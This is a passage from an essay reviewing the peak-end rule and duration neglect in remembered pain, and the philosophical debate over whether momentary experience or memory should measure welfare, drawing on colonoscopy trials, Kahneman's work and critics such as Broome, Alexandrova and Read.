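Pain varies a lot during a colonoscopy, so by this reasoning duration should have affected patients' judgements more than it did. The minute-by-minute ratings may partly explain why it didn't, since Ariely found that running ratings weakened the effect of duration. However, *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* notes that overall judgements in Fredrickson and Kahneman's film study were similar with and without such ratings. A simpler explanation is that Ariely's participants went through dozens of trials in an hour and could easily notice that some were longer, whereas a colonoscopy patient usually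 has only one examination to judge and nothing to compare it with.

The way the information is displayed can also affect people's ratings. Liersch and McKenzie showed some students the rows of discomfort ratings as bar charts, each with room for 50 minutes. Of the students who saw charts, 37% were best described as adding up the discomfort, compared with only 5% of those who saw lists of numbers. Longer episodes also got clearly worse ratings with the charts. In a second experiment, they cut off each chart where the episode ended, and much of the duration effect disappeared. Students had apparently been judging how much of the chart was filled in.

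None of these students had to remember anything, so the charts don't show that duration neglect in memory is an illusion. They do suggest that patients choosing between two treatments would be more likely to consider how long the pain lasts if they saw a chart of the expected pain for each, drawn on the same time axis.

### Whole days and long delays

The rule is least accurate for long stretches of ordinary life. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. In 2009, Miron-Shatz used samples from three countries in which people divided a day into episodes and rated their feelings in each. The average rating, weighted by episode length, best predicted how they judged the day. They largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared the day with others. Kemp, Burt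 and Furneaux had found something similar for holidays of 2 to 16 days, where average happiness best predicted people's judgments both immediately and a month later.

This makes sense if the rule depends on an episode having a clear peak and a clear end. A colonoscopy has an obvious worst moment, and it is over when the instrument comes out. A day usually ends with a routine activity such as brushing one's teeth, which has little to do with how good the day was.

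The rule also weakens over time, at least for holidays. Strijbosch and colleagues describe a study by Geng and others (2013) in which peak and end feelings predicted people's evaluations of a holiday one day and three weeks later, but not seven weeks later. Li and colleagues add that as time passed, people relied more on general knowledge about the event and less on particular moments.

Memories of medical pain seem to last better than memories of holidays. Peak and end pain still predicted the later ratings in the 1996 study, and women who had the modified Pap smear still remembered less pain after a year. These women had already rated their pain five minutes after the test, so they may partly have remembered that rating. People also have far more to talk about and reinterpret after a holiday than after a few unpleasant minutes in a clinic.

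### The evidence in 2026

Li and colleagues write that the peak-end rule competes with an averaging rule and does better when an experience is intense and divides into distinct parts. Their survey of 324 outpatients illustrates how hard it is to separate the two rules. Patients' trust in their doctor correlated .86 with their rating of the end of the visit, .84 with their rating of the visit as it went along, and .83 with their rating of its high points. Patients answered all the questions on one occasion, so a good mood could have raised all of a patient's scores.

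The claim that peak and end matter is well supported for short, unpleasant episodes. The evidence for the end is stronger in one respect, because researchers have randomized endings and found that memories improved. But it is also less consistent, since the ending had no effect in the exercise test and hardly any for whole days. Armitage reads the meta-analysis as showing that the peak matters more than the end. If so, better pain relief at the worst moment might improve a patient's memory of the procedure more than a pause at the end, and it would also reduce the pain.

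Duration hardly matters when people look back on a single episode and nothing draws their attention to its length. This is the best supported of the original findings, since it appears in the colonoscopy studies, in Hsu and colleagues' experiment with randomly assigned lengths, and in the meta-analysis. But people do take duration into account to some extent when they go through many episodes in a row, or when a chart shows them the length.

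In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, average pain predicted memory better than either the peak or the end did, and across the literature it does about as well as the two combined, so the claim that the average adds nothing is wrong. But the average can't explain everything, because Ariely's participants gave very different ratings to trials that differed only in the order of their pain levels.

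## Experience or memory as the measure of welfare, 1996 to 2026

Kahneman and his colleagues had left open whether a doctor may prolong a procedure with milder pain so that the patient remembers it as less unpleasant. In *More pain or less?*, the philosopher Broome (1996) takes up this question. He imagines a surgeon who has just finished a painful procedure and can either stop the pain at once or let it fade gradually.

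### The doctor's choice

Broome thinks she should stop. He suggests that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever, so there should be as little of it as possible. Enjoyment seems different to him, because its value lies in being nice for the person who has it. If a listener would prefer a concert to end right after the best piece, few people would insist that she stay for pleasant but duller music.

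Broome finds the same asymmetry in views about having children. Nearly everyone agrees that a couple should not have a child whose life would be full of pain, but many see no duty to have a child who would enjoy life. Broome doubts that this asymmetry can be made coherent. He uses it to explain the intuition about the surgeon, not to defend it.

His principle doesn't clearly settle the surgeon's case either. If there should be as little pain as possible, distress at remembering a procedure counts too, and so does dread of the next one. Even a full three-minute pause in the colonoscopy trial added only about as much pain as ten minutes rated at half a point. If a better memory spared a patient more dread than that, there would be less suffering overall. But the patient would really have to have felt that dread otherwise, and a lower number on a questionnaire is not enough to show this.

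Armitage also opposes prolonging procedures, at least without telling the patient. He accepts that it could help, because patients with better memories of the procedure may return for screening, and doctors may then catch diseases earlier and treat them more cheaply. But he overstates the evidence for this when he writes that significantly more patients returned after the longer colonoscopy, since the difference was significant only after statistical adjustment.

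Armitage's main objection concerns consent. Doctors need not explain everything, and they routinely tell patients to fast before surgery without saying why. But they should disclose whatever a patient is likely to find significant, and extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit probably qualifies. A doctor who doesn't mention it substitutes her judgement for the patient's. Armitage adds that prolonging the procedure without telling patients is not a "nudge", because a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise and patients can't refuse something they don't know about.

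Telling patients about the change to their procedure might spoil the effect, much as a placebo may stop working once a patient knows what it is. The colonoscopy and Pap smear trials don't show whether it would, because the patients in both were unaware of the change.

Armitage also considers the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits an act with a harmful side effect if the person doing it intends only the good effect. He argues that the doctrine does not apply here because the doctor uses the extra pain as a means to a better memory. This seems wrong, because under the peak-end rule a painless pause would improve the memory even more, so the pain is a side effect of leaving the instrument in place. His second argument is stronger. The doctrine also requires that the good effect be impossible without the harm, and doctors have other ways to get patients to come back, including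 better pain relief at the worst moment.

That leaves consent as the strongest objection, and a doctor could meet it by describing the pause beforehand and letting the patient decide.

### Why pain should add up

Broome and Armitage both count the extra minutes as a harm, even if the patient ends up with a better memory. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin tried to state exactly what anyone who adds up experience in this way has to accept. Their theory starts from three axioms about the total utility of an episode:

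1. Adding a neutral period, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, changes nothing.
2. Making any moment better never makes the whole worse.
3. Swapping one part of an episode for a better part, and leaving the rest alone, makes the whole better.

They proved that, given a technical continuity condition, these axioms hold exactly when the ranking of episodes by total utility is the same as their ranking by

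∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a nondecreasing function that converts ratings into amounts that can be added, with a neutral moment valued at 0. The conversion is necessary because a pain rating of 8 may not be twice as bad as a 4. If one minute at 8 is as bad as three minutes at 4, then after conversion the 8 counts three times as much as the 4. If equal steps on the scale already stand for equal differences in feeling, no conversion is needed and total utility is the area under the curve.

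The third axiom matters most because it implies separability, which means that how good or bad one period is does not depend on the periods before and after it. Judging episodes of pain only by their worst moment satisfies the first two axioms, since neutral time doesn't affect the worst moment and reducing pain never makes it worse. But it violates the third. If an episode contains one minute at 8, replacing ten other minutes at 5 with ten at 2 doesn't change the judgment.

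The proof divides an episode into equal intervals. Separability means that the value of the whole episode is a sum with one term for each interval. The first axiom implies that a minute of pain surrounded by neutral time counts the same whenever it occurs, so the same formula applies to every interval. As the intervals shrink toward zero, the sum becomes an integral.

One consequence is that the order of feelings makes no difference. Only the time a person spends at each level of feeling counts. The order of events can still matter, because it can change how each event feels. A game of tennis, for example, is much less enjoyable straight after a rich lunch than before it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that the ratings already include such changes, and that separability concerns only the order of the feelings.

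Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions whether the order of experiences can be irrelevant. He imagines a man who rates a football game at 6 and the beer afterwards at 7, for a total of 13. If the man drinks the beer first, he rates it at 5 and the game at −3, for a total of 2. But the order changes what the man feels, and the totals correctly favour watching the game first.

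A real counterexample would need the same feelings in a different order. Ariely's heat experiment came close, since people rated rising heat as much more painful overall than the same temperatures in reverse. If each temperature felt the same in both orders, the theory implies that the two trials were equally bad and that people misjudged them. Someone who believes that pain is worse when it increases over time, even if the individual moments feel the same, has to reject separability.

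The surgeon's choice doesn't depend on this dispute about order, because temporal monotonicity follows from the first two axioms alone. Adding a neutral period to an experience doesn't change its overall value, and making that period unpleasant can't improve it. Anyone who accepts those two axioms has to agree that the longer cold-water trial was no better than the shorter one.

None of this proves that experience is what matters. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say their analysis applies only where a "separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion. They claim that this is so for some outcomes, but not that it is so for all.

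They also do not recommend overriding people's choices. Their results undermine one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse their power are better arguments against it.

### The two selves and their measures

Kahneman later described the conflict as one between two selves. The experiencing self is the person living through each moment, and the remembering self is the same person judging the episode afterwards. In their 2005 chapter *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis illustrate the distinction with a music lover who listens to a long symphony on a disc with a scratch that makes a shocking noise near the end. The listener had already enjoyed half an hour of music, so they argue that the noise could ruin only the memory of it, although people would say that it ruined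 the whole experience.

They estimate that a person lives through about 20,000 moments of up to three seconds each in a waking day, and that almost all of them leave no trace in memory. To measure experience, researchers therefore have to record moments as they happen or help people reconstruct them. In experience sampling, a hand-held device prompts people at random times to report what they are doing and how they feel. This is demanding, so Kahneman and others developed the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes, note when each began and ended, and rate their feelings in each. It still relies on memory, but only of specific, recent events, and its results reproduce the daily pattern of moods that experience sampling finds.

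The usual alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. Their answers can differ substantially from their daily experience. In a day reconstruction study of 1,018 working women in Texas, the two kinds of measure correlated only .38. Income correlated .20 with life satisfaction but .05 with average enjoyment during the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, yet reported slightly better moods.

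How the women felt depended heavily on what they were doing. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their enjoyment at 4.68 when socialising with friends and 2.97 when commuting alone. A government might therefore care more about commuting times if it measured welfare by experience, and more about incomes if it used satisfaction.

Satisfaction ratings may also reflect how people in a country tend to answer such questions. The French rate their lives about half a standard deviation below Americans, which is also the gap between employed and unemployed Americans. Kahneman and Riis doubt that the average French worker feels as bad as the average unemployed American. They point out that the French also rate their health lower than Americans do, yet live three years longer. This makes their doubt reasonable, but they had no comparison of daily experience in the two countries to confirm it.

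Official statistics today rely mostly on people's evaluations of their lives, with some questions about recent feelings. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, asks people how satisfied they are with their lives and how happy and anxious they felt yesterday. British Treasury guidance on judging policies uses the WELLBY, a unit equal to one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. In some years, the American Time Use Survey has come closer to day reconstruction by asking people how they felt during particular activities the previous day.

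Health economists mostly use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies time by a weight for the quality of a person's health. If ten years on dialysis are worth as much as eight in perfect health, each year on dialysis counts as 0.8 QALYs. The weights usually come from surveys in which members of the public choose between imagined states of health, so they measure decision utility. Both the QALY and the WELLBY count duration in full, as the 1997 theory requires, but neither adds up feelings recorded from moment to moment.

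### What a sum of moments leaves out

Kahneman called the sum of a person's momentary feelings "objective happiness". Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman’s ‘Objective Happiness’*, argues that it can't be a general measure of well-being, because people learn some relevant things only in retrospect. She uses an example from the philosopher L. W. Sumner: a woman lives happily with a partner and later discovers that he was only using her. She may decide that she was happy but not doing well, or that she was never really happy. Researchers who trust people to judge their own lives have no good reason to reject her revised judgement.

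The woman's anger after the discovery would lower her later ratings, so the sum of her momentary ratings would partly reflect the discovery. Alexandrova considers this reply and rejects it because the woman's revised judgement is about the earlier years, and her ratings from those years remain high.

A better reply is that the colonoscopy patients differ from the deceived woman, who has learned something about her past. A patient who neglects the length of an examination has simply left it out of the judgment. Almost everyone who compared profiles of the two cold-water trials side by side judged the one with more total pain to be worse.

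Alexandrova comes close to saying this. She suggests that feelings may be the only thing that matters for well-being during a painful procedure such as colonoscopy, in which case adding them up is right. For more complicated cases, she proposes showing people the record of their feelings and letting them revise the result to reflect their values. Her argument is a good reason not to use objective happiness to judge whole lives, but it doesn't change the verdict on colonoscopy.

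The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), argues against identifying welfare with a sum of momentary pleasures. He thinks economists do better to rely on people's preferences. One reason to resist the sum is that people care about the course of their lives, and a hard decade may be worth more if it leads to something.

Kahneman and Riis imagine a 60-year-old woman about whom we know only that she was much happier in one of two decades, her thirties or her forties. They see no compelling reason why it should matter which decade was the happier one. This is plausible as long as we know nothing else about her. But people who care about the course of a life usually have in mind what happened in it, which the example leaves out.

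Preferences also have problems as a measure of welfare, since most of the cold-water students preferred the trial with more pain. Hausman's side could say that only well-informed preferences count, which would exclude the students' preference. But then people's actual choices would no longer determine what is good for them, which is much of what Kahneman had been arguing.

In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) suggests that the "separate value judgment" would have to establish that the measure captures everything a person feels at each moment. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. He suggests it would also have to establish that the episode is independent of the rest of the person's life, so that it would add the same amount of utility to any life.

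Read doubts that any episode meets this second condition. People look forward to a party and enjoy remembering it, and these feelings are experiences too, as are bad memories. Read had a painful colonoscopy as a doctoral student, and he writes that recalling it still makes him double up in fear. On this view, the music lover's ruined memory is also part of his experience, because he goes on feeling disappointed. Read concludes that there may be very few episodes, or none, that we can confidently value by themselves, so the whole life may be the only safe unit to evaluate.

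The best reply is that choosing between two versions of a procedure requires knowing only how they differ, including in their after-effects, and not measuring a whole life. A minute of cold water probably has hardly any after-effects, so the verdict on that experiment seems safe. Read has a stronger case for colonoscopy, because the pause is meant to change what patients feel and do later. A record that stops when the instrument comes out includes all the discomfort of the pause but none of its later benefit. This is a reason to measure experience for longer, but it does not show that a patient's overall rating of the procedure is a better measure.

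This answer does not work for Read's other example, Vincent van Gogh. According to legend, he struggled all his life for little reward, and he might still have preferred that life to a happier, unremarkable one. If so, no record of his feelings, however long or complete, would capture what mattered to him. A defender of the 1997 theory can only reply that such a case fails the separate value judgment, which means giving up any claim to measure the value of a life in general.

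### Kahneman's change of view

Kahneman himself gradually gave up that claim. According to Alexandrova, he wrote in 1999 that policy should aim to increase objective well-being instead of satisfaction. By 2005, Kahneman and Riis accepted that evaluations of life are more than flawed reports of experience, because they guide decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives. They cite a study of holidays in which remembered enjoyment predicted whether people wanted to repeat the trip, but enjoyment reported during it did not. The same year, Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden suggested that a life might be better seen as a growing stock of memories than as a flow of pleasures and pains.

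Kahneman went further in a 2018 interview with the newspaper *Haaretz*, quoted by Mitrouchev. He said he had become convinced that "people don't want to be happy" in his sense of the word. He thought they wanted to be satisfied with their lives, and that this was much more important to them. He still considered experience important, but said most people were not interested in it. He was more tentative on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2018), where he said that good endings are really important for anyone who wants good memories, but that the question is how much those memories matter relative to the experience.

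This concedes Alexandrova's main point, that a sum of moments is not a general measure of well-being. It doesn't answer Read, who would count the pleasure of a good memory as experience. It is also a claim about what people want, which does not by itself establish what is good for them. Kahneman had called the cold-water students' preference for the longer trial a mistake.

Mitrouchev takes the change as a reason to judge even medical procedures by remembered pain. On this view, if a patient has had both a short colonoscopy and a longer one with a gentler ending, and remembers the longer one as less bad, a planner should choose the longer one for the next examination. But being satisfied with one's life is different from having a mild memory of a colonoscopy. Most people's satisfaction probably depends on things like family, work and achievements. A patient can care about those and still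 want the doctor to remove the instrument as soon as the examination is over.
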